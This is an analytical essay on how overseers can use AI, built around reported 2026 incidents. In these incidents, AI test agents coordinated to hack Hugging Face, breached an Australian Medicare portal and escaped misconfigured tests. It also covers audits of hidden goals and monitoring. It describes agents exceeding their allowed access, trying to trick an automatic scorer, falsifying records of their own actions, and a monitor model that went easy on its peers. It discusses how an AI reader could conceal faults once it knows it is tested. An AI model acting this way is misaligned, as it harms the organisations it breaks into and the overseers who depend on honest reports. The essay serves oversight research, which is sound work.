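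The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on 19 July led its staff to discover the connection on 20 July. OpenAI had missed earlier chances. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw agents passing messages to each other and reaching forbidden websites. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to a test of the same kind and decided not to stop it. On 5 July, they found a serious compromise of an internal server, made some repairs and restarted the tests two days later. Coverage such as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on these failures, which the public knows about mainly because OpenAI published them.

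An agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending in Australia got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved files that were not public. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI found the breach in a review of past agent runs and had documented it by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI waited another 29 days, then emailed the responsible agency's inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the email a day and a half later. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September.

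Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced an investigation that will also examine why government systems failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* adds that OpenAI's agents had reached data on at least five Australian government websites and that the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents.

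Parliament didn't detect anything, but it established how long each party had taken. Senator Fatima Payman's request produced almost 100 pages of emails and messages in November. They show that the agency rated the incident as low impact, and that its security chief planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. The agency had taken the portal offline three days earlier, so secrecy was no longer needed to protect it, but a government has its own reasons to keep quiet about a break-in it failed to notice.

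After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs for cases in which Claude could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. A misconfigured test at Irregular, an outside testing firm, had left the models online while their instructions stated that they were in a simulation. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

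Google's Gemini also breached three companies in May during tests by the same firm, Irregular. Google told the companies and the federal authorities but not the public. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Google confirmed the incidents only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Anthropic's chief executive had already called for the industry to slow down by then, so the confirmation came at least six weeks after Irregular told Google. The accounts don't explain how the Journal learned of the incidents.

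Courts played no reported part in discovering any of these incidents. One company's disclosure contributed more than most outside institutions did, because it led Anthropic to search its own records within two days. The victims' own monitoring detected an attack in only one case, at a technology company that already used AI to watch its systems. A court or audit office could run similar monitoring without permission, but it would learn only about attacks on itself.

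The companies also disagree about what counts as misalignment. OpenAI calls its agents' behaviour misaligned. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure because its models had false information about where they were, although one model carried on after recognising that its target was real. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google told the Journal that its incidents were not misalignment because Gemini stopped once it realised what it had reached. Google also saw no harm and so no need to publish. A law requiring companies to report "misalignment" would let them decide which incidents qualify. A duty to report any unauthorised access by an AI system would leave them less room for interpretation.

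### How METR investigated

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

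OpenAI gave the investigators a copy of the message board that the agents had improvised, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged three million, a person would need about 150 hours to read one and nearly 100 working years to read them all. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. Its agents divided the work among further agents and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators chose excerpts from this analysis to check themselves. The work used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free. That is nearly 12 times what US House committees spent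 on AI applications in five quarters, according to POPVOX.

They reached three main conclusions:

- About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.
- The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. Stealing the answers was less important. Many had recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.
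- Agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, all of them small and fairly obvious tests.

The investigators' findings improved as they got more access. On their first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. They learned only on the third visit that a word they had taken for a stage of the agents' project was the name of an agent that coordinated much of the work. To check the larger set, they traced 100 randomly chosen messages to the transcripts and concluded that the set covered well over 95% of the relevant messaging.

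OpenAI also barred the investigators from examining the warnings in May, the agents' later break-in at OpenAI itself, and the training that had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, though the investigators say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. They acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they considered whether treating OpenAI harshly would discourage other companies from inviting investigators. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticises these terms and proposes that the law require investigations after serious incidents, with access like that of the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

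### Could a committee or newsroom have reached the same conclusions?

Suppose a Senate committee had GPT-5.6 Sol and $400,000 of computing in July 2026, but no records from OpenAI. It could have read Hugging Face's announcement. If Hugging Face had cooperated, the committee could also have analysed the 17,000 logged events and worked out what the attackers had touched, in what order, and that they were probably AI agents. Some evidence pointed towards OpenAI, since the name of one of its internal servers appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.

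The committee could not have found the message board, counted the agents or learned why they attacked, because that evidence existed only in OpenAI's records. It might well have guessed the wrong motive, since a break-in at a company that stores test answers looks like an attempt to steal them, and OpenAI's own report describes the agents as looking for solutions. Wijk and colleagues had to read the agents' messages to one another to learn that curiosity about the scorer mattered more.

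The committee would have done little better with the records but no AI. It could have searched for obvious words and read a few excerpts, but it could hardly have reconstructed a project involving hundreds of agents. For an incident of this size, an overseer needs both the records and AI. The emails about the Medicare portal, by contrast, filled fewer than 100 pages, which one reporter could read in an afternoon.

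Overseers also need some sign that an incident has occurred before they can request records of it. The Medicare breach prompted no complaint and caused no visible damage, so Australian officials would have had no reason to request the agent's transcript. OpenAI is now searching about 50 petabytes of data for other incidents, with help from its own models. The search costs more than $500,000 a day, which exceeds METR's entire computing budget.

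### What each kind of access can reveal

| Access | What the overseer sees | What it can reveal | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public behaviour tests | Answers and actions of a released model | Habits that appear in ordinary use | Anyone with an account |
| The victim's logs | Traces of an intrusion | That something got in, and what it touched | The owner of the system |
| The developer's logs | The model's actions and often its written reasoning | What it did, with whom and for what stated reason | The developer and invited investigators |
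| Model internals | The trained parameters, their activity and sometimes the training data | Where a behaviour came from, and perhaps a goal the model has not acted on | The developer and a few invited auditors |

Testing the public product would have been a poor way to find the 2026 problems. OpenAI never meant to release the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and even METR could not query it. The models in all four incidents were running in tests or research, most without the safeguards customers get.

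Those safeguards make a large difference. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise the systems around it, and found that ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could cut the rate more than 100-fold. If the rate inside the company were 5%, a tester would need about 60 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour once. At a rate 100 times lower, 0.05%, she would need about 6,000. The public product is much safer on this measure, but an overseer who tests it learns very little about what the same model does inside the company.

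Logs are the most useful source of evidence about past behaviour, provided that overseers check nearly all of them. Anthropic's incidents involved six of its 141,006 runs. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them. Finding all six requires software that checks every run.

Logs can also contain entries that were false when the system recorded them. A nightly fingerprint, of the kind that could help the GAO check an agency's records, reveals only later changes. Wijk and colleagues found no large-scale deception of this kind, but they note that a sufficiently good forgery might leave no trace in a transcript. An independent record from another machine, such as the network's own traffic log, would help because the agent would have to falsify both records to match.

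#### Looking inside the model

Auditors can learn little from logs about a goal that a model hasn't yet acted on. In March 2025 Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested whether auditors could find such a goal. They trained a model to pursue the hidden goal of getting high scores from the scoring system used in its training, including by exploiting that system's known errors. For example, the system supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. The model would not normally admit to this goal.

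Four teams had three days to find an aim that experimenters had planted in an AI model. Three teams could examine the model's parameters and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model, and it failed. This suggests that an overseer with an ordinary account would miss a hidden loyalty that better-equipped auditors could find. But only one team had restricted access, so its failure may partly reflect its choices or bad luck. The experimenters had also planted the aim using documents that described it, which the three successful teams could search for in the training data. A company that deliberately hid a loyalty would presumably keep such documents out of the files it showed auditors.

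AI can do some of this auditing. In July 2025 Anthropic reported that an AI agent working alone found the same model's hidden aim in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when another agent combined the findings of many attempts. AuditBench, a set of tests published in early 2026, contains 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, which they don't disclose when asked. Its AI auditor did best with tools that put many varied questions to the model. Tools for examining the model's internals helped in some cases. Tools that worked well on their own often did not help the auditor. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model.

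Marks's teams needed inside access, while the AuditBench result is more encouraging for outsiders who can only ask questions. The results may differ because of the hidden behaviours involved, since a loyalty that affects many answers is easier to draw out than an aim that rarely shows in them. Neither experiment shows how well auditors would do against a developer that knew their methods and trained its model to pass their audits.

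OpenAI has also tested automated monitoring on the real incident by applying the review system it uses in its products to some of the agents' runs. It reports that the system would have flagged many dangerous actions. That is encouraging, but OpenAI chose runs it already knew were bad and didn't report how often the system flags harmless work. Its staff had also received alerts in June and July but let the tests continue or restart, so better detection would not necessarily have stopped the attack.

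METR wants independent investigators to trace misbehaviour back to the training that encouraged it and to judge whether the developer's remedy would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. OpenAI found in its own review that cheating had increased over the training runs behind the Hugging Face attack, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. Outsiders would need the training records to confirm this. Legislatures would care whether training was at fault, because the same fault can reappear in the next model.

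### When the overseer's AI has the same faults

GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the transcripts for METR, was also one of the models under investigation and accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them, but they could not rule it out. They worried that reading so many messages from other agents might have made it more inclined to cooperate with those agents.

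The investigators did find that Sol was too sympathetic. One agent had submitted a malicious change to a Hugging Face project with a harmless-looking description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second Sol agent to look again, it gave a worse answer, suggesting that the first might have *overstated* the problem because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. Sol also made ordinary mistakes, such as missing a large amount of data for a chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts.

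Models from different companies make similar mistakes, which limits how much an overseer gains by checking one company's model with another's, although a second supplier has other advantages. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of language models in 2025 and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had made them. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found the same year that models used as judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, and that errors became more alike as models improved.

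If two AI readers each missed 20% of the serious incidents in a set of logs and their mistakes were independent, only 4% would escape both. If the second reader instead missed half of what the first missed, 10% would escape both. The second reader would still halve the number of missed incidents, but an overseer who assumed independence would underestimate that number by a factor of two and a half. Both studies dealt with exam questions or the grading of answers, and the mistakes of models reading transcripts for misconduct could be more or less alike. METR's records would be well suited to measuring this, since several companies' models could read the same transcripts and investigators could compare what each one missed.

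An overseer can estimate how often an AI reader misses faults by planting invented cases among the real transcripts. Auditors could use this method to test a monitor of government AI use. If the reader finds all 20 planted transcripts, its true miss rate for faults of that kind could still be as high as about 14%. If it finds all 60 of 60, the rate could be as high as about 5%. The planted faults should include misconduct by the reader's own model and by a rival's, with names and writing style disguised in half of them, to test whether the reader is more lenient toward models related to it.

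This works less well if the model reading the transcripts can tell it is being tested, as models sometimes can. It could then pass by reporting the planted faults and concealing the real ones. Planting faults among real records makes this harder, because to avoid being caught the model would have to judge correctly whether each transcript was planted.

People can also check the AI's work. If it must cite the exact place in a transcript for each claim, staff can read the surrounding text and catch summaries that are too favorable. Checking 200 claims at 15 minutes each would take 50 hours. Staff who read randomly chosen passages without the AI's notes would also find common omissions, such as the agents' interest in falsifying records, which appeared in at least 20% of the transcripts. They would seldom find rare omissions this way.

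Simple programs help too, because a text search can't collude with the agent it is looking for. OpenAI assembled the larger set of transcripts for METR by searching for any run that mentioned the message board's location. An overseer could use searches and counts to choose which records to examine, then use an AI system to interpret them. It could also have an older, weaker model review the same records, since a model that can't plan a deception is safer to trust with a simple question, though it will understand less of what it reads.

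The agents in the Hugging Face attack made detection easier by stating their intentions and openly describing the cheating in their reasoning. When they tried to falsify records, it was to fool an automatic scorer, not people. An AI reader will find much less in the logs of a system that has learned to leave its intentions out of its written reasoning. Overseers of such a system would depend on access to its internals and on records it doesn't control, such as the victim's logs.

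## What can AI not supply, and how do the alternatives compare?

An overseer could obtain a developer's logs, have a good AI system read them and still be unable to make anybody act differently. Sceptics of the whole proposal can therefore make a strong case that overseers fail because they lack the legal power to compel anybody, the right to see records, money, independence from the people they check, or the will to use the powers they have. AI supplies none of these. Overseers who had all of them managed with paper files. AI will help those who lack one to write better reports, but nobody will act on them. Buying AI might even do harm, since a legislature could point to its new licences as proof that it takes oversight seriously.

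### Known facts and no result

After presidents refused to spend money that Congress had approved, Congress passed a law in 1974 to stop them. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act* explains that a president may hold money back for 45 days while asking Congress to cancel the spending. If Congress doesn't agree in that time, the president must release the money.

On Friday 25 September 2026 President Trump asked Congress to cancel $810 million for health, education and other programmes. The budget year ended on 30 September and the House was in recess until after the elections, so the money would expire before Congress could vote. On 29 September the GAO told Congress that this tactic, known as a pocket rescission, was illegal. According to Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026), the opinion was unlikely to have any practical effect unless the GAO sued. Russell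 Vought, the White House budget director, immediately dismissed the opinion as partisan.

AI could hardly have helped. The president had announced the plan in a message to Congress, and the GAO needed only four days to reach its opinion. What it lacked was everything on the sceptics' list:

- **Power and will.** The GAO's head can sue to release withheld money. By November the office had repeatedly found violations but had never sued over them, according to Talking Points Memo's *Dems Warn Trump Is Trying To ‘Ram Through’ His Ally*. Two Democratic senators tried to pass a bill nullifying the cancellation, and a Republican blocked it, as Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) reports.
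- **Information.** Senator Gary Peters accused the White House budget office of refusing to cooperate with GAO audits, according to FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn’t be a White House ‘lackey’*.
- **Money.** Vought noted that Congress had recently tried to cut the GAO's budget.
- **Independence.** Trump nominated Eric Ueland, Vought's deputy, to lead the GAO for 15 years. Peters said the bipartisan commission that should propose candidates had never met to discuss them. A Senate committee approved Ueland 8–7 on 1 December, and the full Senate had still to vote.

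The dispute is partly about what the law means. The White House argues that the 1974 act allows pocket rescissions because it doesn't expressly forbid them. In 2025 the Supreme Court let a $4.9 billion cancellation of foreign aid go ahead without deciding whether it was lawful. Some Republicans also object to the practice, and senators are discussing new limits, but none of this released the money.

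Even a court's finding may not bring a remedy. In September 2025 a federal judge found that Trump had broken the law by firing eight inspectors general, the watchdogs inside government departments, without notifying Congress and giving reasons. Congress had adopted that rule in 2022, after Trump fired two inspectors general in 2020. The judge declined to reinstate the eight, according to CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump*. She pointed out that Trump could fire them again by following the required procedure, as The Washington Times (2025) reported.

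### The Church Committee

On 22 December 1974 the New York Times reported that the CIA had spent years spying on anti-war activists. Five weeks later the Senate voted 82–4 to investigate the intelligence agencies. The U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities* describes what followed. Senator Frank Church, who led the inquiry, and his vice-chairman got President Gerald Ford to promise cooperation. Their staff then obtained records that no outsider had seen, including the "Family Jewels", the CIA's internal account of its misdeeds, and used such reports to work out what else to look for.

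Over 16 months the committee interviewed about 800 witnesses and reviewed 110,000 documents. It uncovered National Security Agency programmes that monitored messages entering and leaving the country, and studied the FBI's long campaign to disrupt political groups and discredit people such as Martin Luther King. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976. Congress passed the 1978 law on intelligence wiretaps by 246–128 in the House and 95–1 in the Senate, according to Barbara Maranzani, writing for History.com.

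At 50 documents an hour, reading 110,000 documents takes 2,200 hours. Even if secret files took ten times as long, the committee's peak staff of 150 could have read everything in about a month. The Historical Office says organising and analysing the material was arduous, so AI would have saved some time. But it could not have replaced Ford's promise, because the inquiry would have had little to analyse without the CIA's files.

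The case supports the sceptics on power and information more than on the will to act. The Senate had shown little interest in such an inquiry until a newspaper report changed its mind within weeks, so will can depend on what people know. The intelligence abuses were secret, and they shocked members of both parties. The 2026 cancellation was public from the start, and the Senate's Republican leader said many of his colleagues agreed with some of the cuts. AI that helps overseers find facts is therefore most likely to produce action when the facts are hidden and would anger people in both parties.

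Exposure can also work without a new law. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Creates the Select Committee on Intelligence* reports that after a former intelligence officer revealed in 1970 that the US Army was spying on civilians, the army quietly ended the programme following a Senate investigation. Exposure is still needed after a law passes, since it took Snowden's leak, 35 years after the wiretap law, to reveal later secret surveillance.

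### What cheaper scrutiny can change

Defenders of AI for overseers can reply that it makes acting easier because scrutiny takes less work. Suppose a committee would spend up to 10,000 hours of staff time to be certain of stopping an abuse. An inquiry that takes 2,000 hours is then worth opening if it has at least a 20% chance of success. If AI cuts the inquiry to 1,000 hours, a 10% chance is enough, so the committee will open some inquiries it would otherwise have skipped. A chair who places no value on embarrassing a president of his own party will still open none. But reporters, watchdog groups and his opponents can do more without him, at least with public records.

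Faster investigations could also produce findings in time to affect decisions. In July 2025 two Democratic lawmakers asked the GAO whether the Energy Department could move money away from wind and solar research. The department had cut wind funding from $137 million to $29.8 million. The lawmakers' account, EIN Presswire's *GAO Investigation Requested by Murray, Kaptur Confirms Energy Department Illegally Steered Funding*, says the department was already committing the money in February 2026, before the GAO ruled against it. AI might have shortened the GAO's legal research, but not the time it spends waiting for agencies to answer its questions.

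Another part of the reply is that AI makes inaction more visible, because an overseer can no longer claim that it lacked the staff to look. A newsroom could use AI to maintain a public list of every GAO finding, the agency's response and whether a committee held a hearing. But inaction was already visible in 2026. The GAO had reported a dozen violations of the 1974 act, and the nominee to lead it said he had avoided reading the reports so as not to prejudge them. People may also get used to violations that have no consequences.

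### When people accept wrong answers

AI can fail to add to an overseer's power, and it can also weaken the overseer's judgment. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and could change their answers. Some of the chatbot advisers always argued for the right answer, and others always argued for the wrong one.

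| | Chatbot always right | Chatbot always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation | Persuaded them 67% of the time | 21% |
| Participants received no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, participants did not learn to distrust a chatbot that was wrong every time. In the last experiment, participants received feedback and followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

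These puzzles were hard (students in an earlier trial got only 47% right), and participants were not supposed to look anything up. Judges and auditors can check sources and know their subjects better, but they often work without feedback. Opposing lawyers never see a judge's private memos, and auditors rarely learn which documents a search missed.

Having the AI explain itself does not reliably stop people from accepting its mistakes. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong recommendations. Prompting people to think first reduced over-reliance, but they liked those systems less, so an institution that chooses tools by staff satisfaction may pick the wrong one. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues (2025) in which people researching products with an AI search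 tool tended to accept its first answer, even on hard tasks where it was often wrong. It also notes that some people reject AI advice that is much more accurate than their own judgment, which can do just as much damage.

An institution can measure both how often its staff wrongly accept an AI's answers and how often they wrongly reject them. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a common method, which is to record how often people drop their first answer for the AI's. Suppose an audit office's staff answer test questions and then see the AI's answers. If there are 100 questions on which the staff were right and the AI was wrong, and they switch to the AI's answer on 30, their over-reliance rate is 30%. The office can also count how often they refuse to switch when the AI was right and they were wrong.

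A more thorough remedy is for the person and the AI to make their judgments separately. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent human and AI judgments improves accuracy. An auditor could list the problems in a contract before seeing the AI's list, then investigate every problem on either list. This takes longer, so it makes most sense for important decisions.

### Skill and public trust

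Young auditors and law clerks learn to judge evidence partly by reading a lot of it. If AI does that reading, an institution could in ten years have nobody able to tell when the AI is wrong. The best evidence for such a loss comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that before four Polish centres introduced AI, their doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found them in 22% of the colonoscopies done without AI. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the drop. The effect may also differ in legal or audit work.

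Overseers could protect these skills by doing a random tenth of their reviews by hand. If a review takes ten hours without AI and five with it, this raises the average from 5 hours to 5.5. The hand-done reviews would also show what the AI tends to miss.

Public trust matters more to a court or an audit office than to most users of AI, because people obey or believe these institutions partly because of their reputation. In FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*, 540 former GAO employees warn that if one party regards the office's leaders as partisan, "even the strongest evidence becomes easy to dismiss." An official facing a critical audit could similarly dismiss its findings as the work of a chatbot. An audit office can answer that charge well if it can show who checked each finding, and against which document. A judge has a harder problem,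 because the losing party is entitled to a person's judgment, and even an accurate AI draft does not provide one if she barely read it.

### Making the president ask first

Since most of these weaknesses appear after an agency has acted, one alternative is to require permission beforehand. Cullen O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes this for the executive's most abuse-prone uses of AI. His example is a system that combines camera footage, purchased data and mortgage applications, spots possible crimes and recommends whom to prosecute. A government could point it at its opponents and ignore its friends. The proposal would work as follows:

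1. Congress lists protected uses. O'Keefe suggests criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country.
2. The law bans AI in those uses unless Congress has approved it. Officials who wilfully break the ban, and suppliers who wilfully help them, face civil and criminal penalties.
3. The law exempts narrow AI systems that seem unlikely to displace many officials, along with testing and development.
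4. Agencies build and test prototypes with a generous budget and brief the relevant committees as they go.
5. The president sends Congress a specific plan, covering the system, its test results, who may use it and for what, and which later changes are allowed.
6. Congress negotiates safeguards, such as an expiry date or regular reports, and passes an ordinary law approving that one deployment. The ban stays in force for everything else.

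In a pocket rescission, the president gets his way if Congress fails to act, whereas under O'Keefe's rule the ban stays in place if Congress deadlocks. This partly answers the objection about will, because opponents of a dangerous system would only have to block a bill.

But Congress must first pass the ban, and the majority that takes over in January is too small to override a veto. Forethought suggests attaching the ban to the annual defence and intelligence bills, which Congress has to pass anyway, and having proposals ready for the next scandal. Enforcement is also a weak point because federal prosecutors work for the president and he can pardon officials. Suppliers may be more cautious, because a later administration could prosecute them.

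The exemptions would also need careful drafting, because an agency might call a system a test while using it on real suspects. O'Keefe concedes that gridlock in Congress could keep useful AI out of government, but argues that an automated executive without stronger oversight would be worse. He adds that early Congresses decided even the number of troops and their daily rations.

### Technical advice and more staff

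O'Keefe would also give Congress its own AI research office, with separate staff for each party and some shared nonpartisan experts. It would resemble the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on technology from 1972 to 1995. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, oversaw the OTA, which produced about 750 reports for committee chairs.

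The Office of Technology Assessment cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million. Meta alone spent $26 million on lobbying last year. Without independent experts, congressional staff depend heavily on briefings from companies like Meta.

Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues that technical capacity established by law survives changes of government better than capacity that depends on the executive. The OTA's history only partly supports this, because it outlived several presidents but closed when Congress ended its funding. The GAO set up a science and technology team in 2019 that has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of AEI calls it "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for the OTA.

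Fellowships bring in experts faster. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places experts in Congress and federal agencies. Outside funders pay for many of these programmes, which critics say too often have ties to the technology industry. Kosar supports the programmes but asks why Congress doesn't hire the experts itself. One reason is that voters tend to think Congress already has too many staff.

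### Comparing the options

| Option | How soon it could work | Yearly cost | How easily somebody could reverse it | Main risk it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools | Weeks, or over a year where security reviews are slow | About $360 a person at Copilot's standard price | Easily, by the supplier or the institution | Too much material to read |
| Congressional approval | Probably years | Small budget, but delays to useful systems | With difficulty, since it takes a new law | Abuse of AI in policing, intelligence and the military at home |
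| Restored OTA | A year or two after Congress funds it | About $100 million | Congress can stop the funding | Reliance on companies and agencies for technical advice |
| Fellowships | Months | Mostly outside money | Easily, when funders leave | Too few technical people |
| More staff | Months | Roughly $200,000 a person | Next year's budget can cut them | Too few people to investigate |

Fellows and a restored OTA complement AI tools, because somebody has to test the tools and notice misleading answers. A chatbot could replace some of the OTA's simpler work, such as explaining how a technology works, but it is a poor substitute for independent advice about the company that made it.

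Hiring more staff is partly a substitute for using AI, which can take over much of the reading that committees once hired people to do. But AI also increases the need for staff, because faster reading leaves more officials to interview and more leads to follow. As the earlier calculation of review capacity implies, the work that AI can't speed up soon limits how much a committee can do. A committee that adopts AI should therefore hire investigators before it hires more people to read documents.

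Congressional approval would reduce the need for later review of the protected uses, where secrecy makes review weakest. It would require more expertise beforehand. Committee staff could use AI to test the president's claims about a proposed system, but access to AI cannot replace the legal power to reject it.

A year of Copilot for an office of 50 costs less than a tenth as much as one investigator, so a committee seldom has to choose between buying AI tools and hiring people.
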